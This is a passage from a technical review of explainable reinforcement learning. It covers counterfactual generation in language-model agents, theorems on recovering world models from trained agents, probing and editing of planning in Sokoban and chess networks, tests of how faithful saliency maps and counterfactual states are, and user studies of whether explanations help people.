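In an agent built on a language model, some of the noise is known, because the program can store the random numbers it uses to write text. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each at random from a list of probabilities. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) draws tokens by the Gumbel-max method, then changes the input and replays the same random numbers. Stability keeps the new text close to the old, because a token changes only if the new input raises another token's probability relative to its own. The Gumbel-max model describes how this software works, so nobody has to assume it. The same would be true of a policy network whose program drew its actions this way.

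If nobody stored the Gumbel numbers used to generate a text, a procedure from *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) can sample values that would have produced it. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies this to student writing. It recovers noise that fits a student's text, then changes the target score in the prompt to generate a better or worse version. The causal model is again an assumption here, because the student did not write the text by sampling with Gumbel noise.

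Replaying the noise token by token may not preserve the meaning of an agent's action, which usually matters more than its wording. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) therefore groups actions by meaning and reasons about the groups, which requires no access to the model's internals. In a game of social choices and two writing tasks, its counterfactuals were more consistent in meaning than those of token-level methods.

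The agent's environment is harder to replay. A researcher who can restore it to an earlier point can try both choices from there. However, *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) proves only that such replays identify the average difference between two choices, which answers the forward question.

*Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026) combines the known and unknown noise in one causal model. Its agent configures a mobile phone network from an operator's written request and reports the result. The operator then asks what would have happened with a different request. The program replays the stored token noise with the new request to get the agent's new settings. To estimate how the phone network would have performed, it trains a neural network to infer which random conditions in a simulator would best account for the observed performance,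 then reruns the simulator under those conditions with the new settings.

In 100 test cases, the method's average error in predicted data speeds was 0.15, compared with 0.28 for running the new request on the real system, where the random conditions had changed. The "real" system was a more detailed simulator, so Farzaneh and colleagues could replay its random seed to find the true answer. An operator of a physical network could not replay the same conditions to check. The researchers also calibrate the method to return a small set of reports that very probably includes one close to the truth.

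## How far a trained network fixes what can be explained

Even exact transition probabilities do not determine what would have happened in a particular case if the agent had acted differently. The dispute over what a trained network contains is therefore mostly about predictions, such as what the robot expects to happen if it goes up. Yau and colleagues proved that no general method can recover such expectations from an ordinary agent after training. Richens and colleagues, and also Letcher and colleagues, proved that under certain conditions one can recover the transition probabilities, from which anyone can calculate what to expect. These theorems do not contradict each other because they rest on different assumptions.

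### Why the theorems do not contradict each other

In Yau and colleagues' example, two routes lead through different middle states to equal rewards, so no one can infer the agent's route from the value of the starting state alone.

Letcher and colleagues start with much more information: the Q-values for every state and action, the policy and the rewards. In an environment without chance events, almost any single reward function is enough to determine where each action leads. Yau and colleagues' example is an exception because its middle states have equal values, so even the full Q-table does not show which action leads to which middle state. Such exceptions make up a negligible fraction of all possible reward functions, but they are common in practice because designers often give a reward only at the goal.

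When outcomes depend on chance, Q-values for one reward are usually not enough to determine the probability of each outcome. The robot's Q-values for its original task were consistent with any risk of falling from 0 to 25%, and Q-values for a second task were needed to identify the actual risk. That calculation assumed exact Q-values. If the robot's network estimated the value of going up on the second task as 0.70 instead of 0.75, the same equations would give a 22% risk of falling and a 12.5% chance of staying at the junction, even though the robot never stays there.

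Letcher and colleagues give limits for this kind of error. In one favourable case, there is a goal for each state and the policy ignores the goal. If the errors in an action's Q-values add up to ε over all the goals, the errors in its transition probabilities add up to at most 4ε / (1 − 2ε). For ε = 0.05 that is 0.22, enough to move 11 percentage points of probability from one outcome to another. In a grid of 68 squares, keeping ε at 0.05 requires an average error of only 0.0007 per goal.

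Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved another recovery theorem, which says that if an agent responds nearly optimally to every local change in its environment, its choices determine an approximate causal model of the parts that affect its reward. *Math for AI safety* (2026) introduces the theorem with an agent that chooses between two treatments, where a hidden variable determines which one works. An experimenter makes a local change by altering the probability of that variable, then watches how the agent's choice changes.

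| Result | What the explainer has | Rewards or goals | Accuracy assumed | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yau and colleagues | One value estimate | One reward, with a tie between routes | Exact | The expected route is undetermined |
| Adamczyk; Letcher and colleagues, without chance events | All Q-values | One known reward that separates all states | Exact, or with small errors | Every next state is determined |
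| Letcher and colleagues, with chance events | All Q-values and the policy | In general, as many known rewards as states | Exact, with limits for approximate values | All transition probabilities are determined |
| Letcher and colleagues, counterexample | All Q-values for every policy and discount factor | One known reward | Exact | The probabilities can remain undetermined |
| Richens and colleagues | The agent's choices | Many known goals with several steps | Any failure rate below 1 | Approximate probabilities, better for longer goals |
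| Richens and colleagues, myopic agents | The agent's choices | Goals for the next state only | Optimal choices | Nothing about any single probability |
| Richens and Everitt | Choices in many altered environments | One known reward | Nearly optimal choices | An approximate causal model of what affects the reward |

Many agents train on a single task in one environment with chance events, and none of the recovery theorems guarantees anything about them. But the negative results concern only the values such an agent's network outputs, so they don't show that the network lacks the information.

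### Three ways for a reason to be missing

People who say that training discards an agent's reasons may mean any of three things:

- The information is missing from the network's outputs. The robot's two Q-values, 0.125 and 0.25, do not reveal the stairs.
- The information is missing from the network's hidden activations, the numbers that its inner layers compute on the way to an output. These layers could still distinguish a dangerous route from a long one before the last layer merges both into 0.125.
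- The information is present, but the agent does not use it to choose.

Yau and colleagues' theorem supports only the claim about outputs. They write that they "do not try to understand the internal computations" behind a Q-value.

The recovery theorems don't show that an agent uses the model people extract from it. Suppose the robot stores its Q-values for both tasks in tables. Together, these values determine the 25% risk exactly. But when the robot acts, its program looks up 0.125 and 0.25 and takes the larger number, without using a probability of falling at any step.

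Letcher and colleagues' results on Reacher, a simulated arm, also suggest that the agent did not choose its movements by planning with the extracted model. That model was far more accurate than the agent's Q-values, and if the agent had planned with it, those values should have been accurate too. Some of the model's accuracy probably came from the extraction method, which used the exact reward function and fitted a deterministic model.

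To find out what information an agent uses, researchers first train a probe, a small classifier that tries to read some fact from the network's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the fact, but not that the agent uses it, so researchers must then edit the activations that carry it and see whether the agent behaves differently. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) points out that the edit should not damage unrelated information, since a broken network also behaves differently.

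### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

The best evidence of this kind comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets. The agent can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned the game without a world model. Its network has three layers. Each layer has a memory laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for every square, and the network updates these memories three times before each move.

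Bush and colleagues trained two probes on the network's 32 activations for each square. One predicted whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. The other predicted whether the agent would step onto the square, and from where. Each probe had only 160 weights, so it could not easily have solved the puzzle by itself, and both did far better than probes given the board instead of the activations.

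The predictions for all the squares form a map of planned routes, which grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In one level, the network first planned to push a box down a short corridor, where the agent would have blocked its own way, and then switched to a longer route. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, the 15 extra updates made the probes' predictions more accurate, as one would expect if the network was still improving its plan.

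To test whether the plans affect behaviour, the researchers built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. They edited the agent's memory by adding the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route. At the start of the long route, they added its pattern for the direction that follows that route. An edit counted as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

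| Layer edited | Agent's path | Agent's path, random patterns | Box's path | Box's path, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

The random patterns' success rates on the agent's path had standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points, so some of them steered the agent quite often. The result for boxes in the first layer is therefore rather weak, but the result for the third layer leaves little doubt that the agent acts on these plans. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a different type of network and in a small version of Pacman. They consider it an open question whether an ordinary agent in an ordinary environment would learn to plan.

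### How the network builds a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in a similar Sokoban network. They could read the plan without a probe because 59 of the network's 96 channels (32 in each layer) hold planned paths. For example, a high value at a square in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. Erasing what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to only 37 of them, chosen at random, reduced it by 41.3%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 channels that don't hold paths.

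The network's weights extend a path by copying activation from one square to the next in the channel's direction. Taufeeque and colleagues describe this as part of a transition model, because it encodes where a push takes a box. Obstacles add negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase it. If two directions are active at the same square, they suppress each other until only the stronger remains. When Taufeeque and colleagues cut the connections between two such directions, both paths stayed active.

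One Sokoban level bears on Yau and colleagues' example. Two routes for a box are equally good, so the value of the position cannot show which one the agent will take. The network's activations show both routes at first, then only the one the agent takes, because a slight built-in preference for "down" over "right" breaks the tie.

Someone who asks "why not the other route?" would therefore have to examine the early updates, before the network suppresses the alternative. An obstacle would show up there as negative numbers, but the path channels contain no comparison of route lengths, even though each step reduces the agent's reward by 0.1. The agent usually takes the shorter route because that route connects the box to the target first, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

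Their edits also show that probes can mislead. Editing the channels for the agent's own movement changed its next action as intended in 53.2% of cases, while using a probe's pattern instead did so in 20.7%. They conclude that the probes partly relied on channels that are only correlated with the plan.

In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026), a four-layer Sokoban network starts with a more complete plan than a two-layer one, but the smaller network catches up over the next few moves. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave teams of AI agents a trained Sokoban player and asked whether it planned. The teams had no access to the web or to Bush and colleagues' results, and on average they rediscovered 8.3 of the 11 findings. They did better on the probing results than on the interventions, and did not discover that the player searches from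 both ends. This is modest support for the original findings, though Chung also worked on the original paper.

### A chess network that finds the move and plays another

Researchers have also found look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program. Leela normally combines a network with a search through possible moves, but *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied its policy network alone. That network had learned to imitate the results of the search, so its training encouraged look-ahead more than training only on rewards would.

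Jenner and colleagues selected about 22,500 chess puzzles that the network solves but a weaker one does not. They ran the network on each puzzle and on a slightly altered board, then copied the activations for one square from the altered run into the original. The square that most affected the network's choice of move was often the destination of the third move, the player's next move after the opponent's reply. Replacing that square's activations in the tenth layer reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the unrelated squares averaged 0.55. A probe also predicted the third move with 92% accuracy. The puzzles were chosen because they seemed to require look-ahead, so these figures do not describe chess in general.

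In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found weaker traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh. Cruz also tested positions with two roughly equal lines of play. Disturbing the third move of one line often made the network more likely to start the other. This nearly answers "why not?" because it shows that the choice depends on what would follow in the rejected line. Cruz could not determine whether the network was planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

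Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, show that such a plan need not decide the move. They applied the network's final move-selecting step to each inner layer to see which move each would have produced. In 8,648 puzzles, an inner layer gave the winning move but the last layer gave another, usually a quieter one. The look-ahead was still active, but something else outweighed it. A probe could still read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, and cutting a connection that carries this information made the winning move even less likely.

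Sandmann and colleagues suspected that Leela had learned to prefer safe play. When they edited its activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles. In a broader set of 10,000, the same edit gained 519 solutions and lost 129. In 97% of the 8,648 puzzles, Leela's value estimate was higher after the winning move than after the move it chose. An explanation based on that estimate would therefore support the winning move, which the policy had rejected.

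A failed edit is hard to interpret too. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested a language model that navigates a grid. Probes could read the agent's surroundings from its activations, but none of 456 edits to a single layer changed its next action. Replacing the activations in all layers at once always changed it. The information about the surroundings was probably spread across layers, so the failed edits do not show that the model ignored it.

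### Which questions a plan can answer

A plan read from the activations shows what the agent intends and may help predict what it will do next. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) compared predictions from agents' inner states with predictions from running the agent in a learned world model. Action predictions from internal plans were more robust when the world model was poor, but the results for predicting events were mixed. The plans of agents built to plan were also much more informative than the activations of other agents.

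To answer the forward question, one could put the robot in the state that follows the user's action and read its new plan. In Sokoban, the rules determine that state. At the junction, however, whether the robot reaches the corridor or the stairs depends on chance, and a plan to go up and then along the corridor would not include a fall. In chess, the only uncertainty is the opponent's moves, so the Sokoban and chess experiments do not show whether a network would represent a 25% risk.

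No plan could show what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently. For example, a robot's activations at a given moment might contain an estimate of how often its wheels slip, but not whether a wheel would have slipped on a route it did not take.

### An experiment that could settle the dispute

In environments with chance events, Letcher and colleagues extracted models only from agents trained on several goals. They did not test whether a model extracted from an agent trained on a single task in such an environment can predict the results of actions the agent rejects.

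Suppose a robot learns to reach the goal in a building with hundreds of junctions, each painted a different colour. At some junctions, going up risks a fall. At others, going up leads to a safe detour that is just long enough to give the same Q-value. The colours are arbitrary, so the robot can learn only from experience what lies above each junction. After training, researchers fit a probe to the activations at some junctions and use it to predict the risk of falling at the rest. They then check the predictions by sending the robot up from those junctions many times in the simulator.

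A probe that sees only the colours or the Q-values should do no better than guessing. If a probe on the activations also does no better than guessing, that would support the case for keeping records during training, although a different probe might still succeed. If the activation probe predicts the risks well, the network has kept information about risk that is missing from its Q-values. Researchers could then edit the activations to lower the risk estimate they encode. At the original junction, going up becomes the better choice once the risk is below one in six, so a robot that uses the estimate should switch to going up at about that point.

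Some of the robots should also train on misleading records, as Yau and colleagues' blackjack player did. If a robot's records contain twice as many falls as the real stairs would cause, a model of its expectations should show the inflated risk. A method that returned the true risk would be describing the real stairs instead of the robot's expectations.

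## Whether the explanations are true of the agent

Even if a network contains the reason for an agent's choice, an explanation can get that reason wrong. "I avoided the stairs" sounds just as convincing if the robot was really responding to the colour of the floor. Researchers check faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the agent computes and does, in three main ways:

- If the explanation is an altered state, they run the policy network on it and see whether the agent takes the other action. They call the share of states that pass this test validity.
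- If the explanation comes from an extra model, such as an influence predictor, they see how well that model predicts the agent's choices or values.
- If the explanation gives a reason, they change the thing it mentions and see whether the agent's behaviour changes accordingly.

*A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that researchers commonly use a version of the last check, in which they remove whatever the explanation marks as critical and measure how much worse the agent performs. A large drop supports the explanation, but the agent may also play badly because the altered screen is unlike anything it saw in training.

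Scores from different checks are not comparable. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) breaks each criterion down into the comparisons it makes, how it assesses them and how it combines the results. Criteria that differ in these choices can rank the same explanations differently.

### Moving the bricks

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen tested the reasons researchers give for agents' behaviour. Of the 46 claims they collected from papers that used saliency maps, 40 offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further evidence, which in one case was more saliency maps. Some claims could not be tested, such as one that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy.

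"Exploratory Not Explanatory" puts claims based on saliency maps into a standard form that an experiment can contradict: a certain object is salient, so the agent has learned to recognise something, which leads it to behave in a certain way. The paper then uses ToyBox, a set of Atari games that let researchers control the position of every object. When researchers move an object, the game draws the new screen itself, whereas blurring pixels produces a screen the game would never draw.

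The first case was Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. The saliency map highlighted a tunnel through the wall of bricks, which fits a popular claim that agents learn to aim at tunnels. If that claim explained the map, the tunnel should have stayed highlighted when Atrey and colleagues shifted the whole wall sideways. But the highlighting dimmed when they moved the wall left and brightened when they moved it right.

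In saliency maps for Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to guide its route. The researchers reset the score at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. These changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, usually because it died early, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. The maps correctly showed that the score mattered, but they gave almost no indication of which changes would reduce the reward most.

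The last claim was that the agent watches for nearby enemies so it can avoid them. In 1,000 recorded frames, one of the five enemies became somewhat more salient as it came closer (a correlation of −0.28 with distance). But when the researchers changed the enemies' positions, all five correlations were between −0.07 and 0.07, and none was statistically significant.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses about an agent but not for explaining its behavior. Their experiments support this conclusion, but they don't show that the agents lacked the abilities in question, because in the Breakout and enemy cases the researchers measured the maps and not the agents' play. The Breakout agent might aim at every tunnel regardless of what the map highlights. Testing this would require recording where it sends the ball.

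Later work automated parts of this testing. Huber and colleagues benchmarked five saliency-map methods on four Atari games. They replaced the agent's learned weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting with the output layer. A map that reflects what the agent has learned should then change. The maps from Greydanus and colleagues' blurring method changed relatively little when the output layer was randomized, even though that layer determines the value of each action. This happened because the method's formula adds up the changes in all the actions' outputs. Counting only the chosen action's output largely fixed the problem.

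Another test hid the whole screen and uncovered it 84 pixels at a time, starting with those the map ranked highest. With a good map, the agent's preference for its original action should return quickly. When the test covered the screen with random noise, randomly generated maps beat every method in two of the four games. Two methods improved after Huber and colleagues changed how the methods hid pixels while making the maps, but the changed versions did about as badly as random maps when the test used black instead of noise. The scores therefore depended heavily on whether the test and the method hid pixels in the same way.

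### Running the policy on the altered frame

Counterfactual states are easier to check, because anyone who can run the policy can see whether it chooses a different action in the counterfactual state. Huber and colleagues ran this check on GANterfactual-RL and on the earlier method by Olson and colleagues.

| Agent | GANterfactual-RL | Olson and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Pacman, highest rewards for eating blue ghosts | 59% | 28% |
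| Pacman, rewarded for power pills | 49% | 20% |
| Pacman, rewarded for surviving | 46% | 20% |
| Space Invaders, normal | 70% | 18% |
| Space Invaders, unable to see its own cannon | 53% | 17% |

The Pacman agents had five actions and the Space Invaders agents six, so an agent that picked actions at random would take the desired one 20% of the time in Pacman and 17% in Space Invaders. In four of the five rows, the older method did no better than chance, or barely better. GANterfactual-RL did much better, but the captions on about half of its Pacman frames still gave an action that the agent would not have taken.

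This check is also flawed, because it tests what the agent does in a frozen scene. The agents normally receive four successive frames, which show how things are moving. GANterfactual-RL generates only one frame, so Huber and colleagues gave the agent four copies of it.

In *SAFE-RL*, Samadi, Koufos and colleagues (2024) generated all four frames and repeated the comparison with newly trained agents. In Space Invaders and Ms Pacman, the order reversed, with Olson and colleagues' method reaching a validity of 71–100% and GANterfactual-RL only 25–41%. But Olson and colleagues' method did this by generating repeated scenes, many of them implausible. A generator could score 100% on counterfactuals for moving left by always producing the same picture, as long as that picture made the agent move left. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* reproduces a frame from Olson and colleagues'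 method in which the agent supposedly moves left, although Ms Pacman is not on the screen.

Samadi and colleagues' own method trains its generator on the real agent's responses rather than a discriminator's imitation of them, and uses a saliency map to limit which parts of the screen change. Its validity was 99–100% on a simulated motorway but only 39–57% in the same two Atari games. The check is therefore still necessary even when the generator is trained on the agent's responses.

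Olson and colleagues had rejected this kind of measurement and relied on user studies instead. They call the policy's probability of the desired action misleading because it can be high for images that people immediately recognise as fake, or for images with changes too small to see. Their objection shows that one must check plausibility as well as the agent's action (in the bike-sharing comparison, 18% of the GAN method's states broke a rule). But if the agent doesn't take the other action in the altered frame, the frame is not a counterfactual state, however helpful people find it.

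### Do the influence predictors add up?

Alabdulkarim and colleagues tested whether influence predictors could reproduce the agent's decisions, because the predictors do not generate states. In MiniGrid, the small grid world of their first experiment, they added up the predictors' outputs for each action, counting dangers as negative. The agent's chosen action had the highest total 72% of the time. A classifier trained on the same numbers predicted the action correctly 76% of the time. In "critical" states, where at least one predictor exceeded 0.1, the action with the highest total matched the agent's choice 83% of the time. Where the positive predictor exceeded 0.2, that predictor alone identified the agent's action every time.

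The last two figures are less impressive than they look, because the predictors had a discount factor of 0.5 and no reward was larger than 1. An accurate predictor can therefore exceed 0.1 only within four moves of a goal or a danger (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125), and 0.2 only within three. The perfect score shows that the agent heads for a goal once it is at most three moves away. Users are more likely to need an explanation farther from the goal, where the routes divide.

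In Crafter, the researchers compared values instead of actions. Over nine runs from different starting points, the sum of the predictors differed from the agent's own value estimate by an average of 3.13%.

The two experiments differ partly for a mathematical reason. If each predictor estimates the reward the agent's own policy will collect from one source, and all use the agent's discount factor, the estimates must add up to the agent's value, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The Crafter predictors learned from the agent's own behaviour with the same discount factor of 0.95, so their sum should match the agent's value.

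Each MiniGrid predictor assumes that the agent will pursue a single source of reward, so their total can be wrong even if they have all learned perfectly. For going down at the junction, the goal adds 0.25 but the assumed return to the stairs subtracts 0.0625, so the total is 0.1875 instead of 0.25. The error doesn't change the agent's choice here, but it could reverse the choice in other cases.

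The discount factors also differed, with 0.99 for the MiniGrid agent and 0.5 for the predictors. Suppose reaching the goal earns 1 and a fall earns −1. One route reaches the goal in three moves with a 5% risk of a fall on the first, and another reaches it safely in ten. At 0.99, the risky route is worth 0.88 and the safe one 0.91, so the agent takes the safe one. At 0.5, the values are 0.19 and 0.002, so the predictors would rate the risky route higher even if they assumed the agent's own policy. Some of the 28% disagreement probably comes from this mismatch and some from the predictors' separate aims, but the published figures do not show how much each contributes.

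The Crafter result is better evidence, though it tests only the total. If one predictor is too high and another is too low by the same amount, the total is still right but the explanation is wrong. Large rewards can also hide errors in small ones. The diamond was worth 50, while every other achievement was worth between −1 and 1. Twenty moves before the agent collects the diamond, its discounted value is about 18, so an error of 0.5 in a prediction about a zombie changes the total by less than 3%. The comparison also covered only the path the agent chose, while a "why not?" explanation depends equally on the path it rejected. A better test would have the agent take the user's action many times in the simulator and compare the rewards from each source with that source's predictor.

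### The missing test of reverse world models

Singh and colleagues' reverse world model generates a picture meant to show the state in which the agent would have done what the user wanted. Their results all come from a user study. They report no test of whether the policy takes the desired action in the generated state, although the explanation is true only if it does.

The test would not be difficult:

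1. Collect many moments when the agent did something other than what a user might have wanted, and generate the earlier state for each.
2. Give the generated image to the policy. DreamerV3's policy also uses a summary of the past, so the program should combine the image with the agent's actual history up to that moment.
3. Count how often the policy takes the desired action, and compare this with how often it does so in the real state and in states picked at random from the training data.
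4. Rebuild some of the generated scenes in the simulator and let the agent act there, in case it was responding to a flaw in the drawing.

Singh and colleagues' coffee-making agents might well pass, because the generated pictures mostly showed the one layout each agent could handle. A good result would therefore be weak evidence about an agent that has learned to handle many layouts.

### Testing a sentence before anyone reads it

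Explanations in words are harder to check because one sentence can contain several claims. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called FAX that tests each claim separately. A language model drafts an explanation with the help of standard tools, then splits it into claims. If the draft attributes an agent's action to nearby iron, for instance, FAX removes the iron from the state and runs the policy again. FAX deletes or rewrites claims that fail the test.

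The comparison of systems uses three Crafter agents trained with different rewards: one looks for diamonds, one hoards items and one avoids attacking monsters. Two agents can take the same action in the same state for different reasons, so general knowledge of the game is not enough to explain them. For each explanation, a language model writes five predictions of what the agent would do after some change to the state. A program then makes the changes and runs the agent, and the explanation's score is the share of correct predictions.

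| System | Faithfulness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| With explanation tools, no testing of claims | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| The same, but told to reflect on its draft | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| FAX | 0.46 | 0.97 |

Asking the model to reconsider its draft made almost no difference, while testing claims against the agent more than doubled the score. However, the comparison favours FAX, which checks its claims by editing states and is then scored on edited states. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they did not give the other systems the same number of queries to the agent. The predictions also come from the explanation itself, so those from a simple explanation may be easier to get right. Even with FAX, more than half of the predictions were wrong.

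Removing one thing at a time can also lead to rejecting a true reason. Suppose the robot avoids the upper route both because of the stairs and because a crate blocks the corridor. Removing only the stairs would not change its route, so FAX would count the claim about the stairs as refuted. Avoiding this error requires removing the two obstacles both separately and together.

### Checks to require

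Anyone who offers an explanation of an agent's choice should report the checks that apply to it:

- **Altered states:** how often the real policy takes the desired action when it receives input in its usual form, compared with chance, and how many of the states are plausible and specific to the question.
- **Extra models:** how accurate each part is, not only the total, for both chosen and rejected actions, with the agent's own policy and discount factor.
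- **Stated reasons:** a prediction, made in advance, of how the agent's behaviour will change when someone changes the thing mentioned, together with a change that should make no difference.
- **Claimed expectations:** whether the method reports the false expectation of an agent trained on misleading records, or only what is true of the environment.

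## Whether the explanations help people

An accurate explanation of an agent may not help the person who asked for it. To find out whether it does, researchers have to give people a task with a right answer and see whether those with the explanation do better. Few have done so. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning (XRL), of which only 16 included a user study.

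Results from the existing studies depend heavily on the task. Some studies ask people to predict an agent's next move, while others ask them to work out what is wrong with it, recognise its goal or choose the better agent for a job. Most also ask people how much they liked the explanation.

### Predicting the next move

Alabdulkarim and colleagues tested their experiential explanations, the sentences their influence predictors produce, on 81 people. In each of three rounds, participants saw a grid with an agent, a goal and coloured objects, some of them dangerous, and guessed whether the agent would go up or down. In the first round, the program decided which objects were dangerous only after the participant had answered, so that everyone started with a wrong guess. The dangerous objects stayed the same for the next two rounds, which were the ones that counted. After each guess, all participants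 saw what the agent did, and three of the four groups also saw an explanation.

| Explanation | Second round correct | Third round correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiential sentence | 90.5% | 95.2% | 85.7% (18 of 21) |
| Average Q-values of both routes | 81.0% | 81.0% | 66.7% (14 of 21) |
| Heatmap of the agent's values | 78.9% | 78.9% | 63.2% (12 of 19) |
| None | 75.0% | 70.0% | 55.0% (11 of 20) |

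Someone who guessed would get both right 25% of the time. Alabdulkarim and colleagues report that only the difference between the first and last groups was significant at the 5% level, meaning that a gap this large would arise less than 5% of the time if the explanations made no difference. But the chi-squared value they print, 4.404 with 3 degrees of freedom, is below the 7.81 needed for significance. Comparing two groups usually involves 1 degree of freedom, for which the threshold is 3.84, so the 3 may be a slip. Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups, gives p = 0.04 for the counts in the table. However, the experiential group took part in three comparisons, and a standard correction for that would lower the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017. The results are therefore weak evidence that the sentences beat no explanation, and weaker evidence that they beat Q-values or heatmaps.

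It is also unclear why the explanations helped. A typical one said that one route passed "dangerous blue obstacles", which is nearly all participants needed to know for the next round. The Q-values and the heatmap did not identify the danger. The study does not show whether people would have done just as well with the same sentence written by hand, without any influence predictors.

The task offered only two choices in a very simple world. Alabdulkarim and colleagues also set out to learn whether their explanations work in more complex settings, but the preprint reports only automated tests for Crafter. Its appendix lists new appearances for the game's objects, such as ducks in place of zombies. These changes would stop participants from relying on what they already know about such games, but the preprint gives no results from people who saw them.

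Gajcin and Dusparic used a harder prediction task to compare RACCER, which looks for counterfactual states the agent could reach, with GANterfactual-RL, which generates them. For each of two agents, participants studied ten situations from the dragon-shooting game with counterfactual states beside them, then predicted the agent's action in ten new situations without explanations. The 63 people in the RACCER group were right 76.2% of the time and the 58 in the GANterfactual-RL group 70.9% (p = 0.0185), a difference of about one answer in twenty. Since everyone received counterfactual states, the study cannot show that either method is better than no explanation.

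### Working out what is wrong

Olson and colleagues chose a diagnostic task because an earlier study by Andrew Anderson and colleagues had found that people who use explanations to predict an agent's actions can do worse than chance. They trained two Space Invaders agents with almost the same average score, one of which could not see its own ship. Sixty people watched a video of each agent and said which one they thought was faulty. They then studied ten explanations for each agent and answered again.

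Half of the participants saw generated counterfactual states. The other half saw a real frame chosen from 25 million recorded frames, the most similar one in which the agent had acted differently. The share who picked the faulty agent rose from 57% to 90% with the generated states. It fell from 63% to 47% with the real frames, although that drop could be due to chance. Nobody in either group had identified the exact fault from the videos alone. After seeing the explanations, 60% of those given generated states identified it, compared with 17% of those given real frames. Random guessing would identify both the agent and the fault 12.5% of the time.

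Only one group improved, though both saw the agents a second time and a chart summarising their own answers, so neither of these explains the improvement. Realism does not explain it either, because people in a separate test rated the generated frames as less realistic than the real ones (4.0 against 5.0 on a scale from 1 to 6). The problem with the real frames was that many differed from the original scene in too many ways. One participant wrote of not knowing how the changed frame "related to the decision to move or shoot".

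The success is surprising because these generated states did little or no better than chance when Huber and colleagues checked their faithfulness. The frames still revealed the fault because the generator never moved the faulty agent's ship. People could use that clue even if the frames were wrong about what the agent would do. However, Olson and colleagues had adjusted a training setting for the faulty agent to make the changes easier to see, which they could do only because they already knew which agent was faulty.

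Singh and colleagues found a large effect in their study of reverse world models. Participants had to work out which change to the kitchen had made the coffee-making agent go wrong. They chose one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right. All 70 participants saw the video and the snapshots, but only the 37 in the explanation group saw the generated pictures of what the agent would have expected.

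| What had changed | With generated pictures | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Someone removed an object the recipe did not need | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| Someone moved an object the recipe needed | 86.5% | 33.3% |
| Someone blocked an object the recipe needed | 62.2% | 27.3% |
| Someone removed an object the recipe needed | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| All four | 64.9% | 26.5% |

The difference was significant in each case, and the pictures did not slow people down. Participants averaged 3.55 minutes per case with the pictures and 3.68 without.

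These results are much more convincing than those for influence predictors, but they do not show that reverse world models are the better method. The control group saw no explanation, and the task differed from the one used to test influence predictors. Each agent had trained in only one kitchen, so participants could find the answer by comparing pictures of it before and after the change. A screenshot of the original kitchen might have helped as much, which a third group could have tested. The study also did not ask participants to fix the kitchen and see whether the agent then succeeded, which is what Singh and colleagues hope their explanations will let people do.

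### Recognising goals and choosing agents

People may be able to predict an agent's next action without knowing its goal. Huber and colleagues tested how well people understood the goals of three Pacman agents, which were trained to eat blue ghosts, to eat power pills or to survive. Participants saw five scenes for each agent and picked the objects that mattered most to its strategy. The average score, out of 3, was 0.80 for the 30 people who saw no counterfactual states, 1.18 for the 28 who saw states generated by Olson and colleagues' method and 1.65 for the 23 who saw states generated by GANterfactual-RL. The GANterfactual-RL group scored significantly higher than each of the others.

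This result may be biased. Huber and colleagues recruited 30 people for each group and excluded some, for instance because they never looked at the counterfactual states. That rule could remove inattentive people only from the groups that were shown these states. The GANterfactual-RL group lost seven people and the control group lost none. The GANterfactual-RL group also started with the most favourable attitude towards AI.

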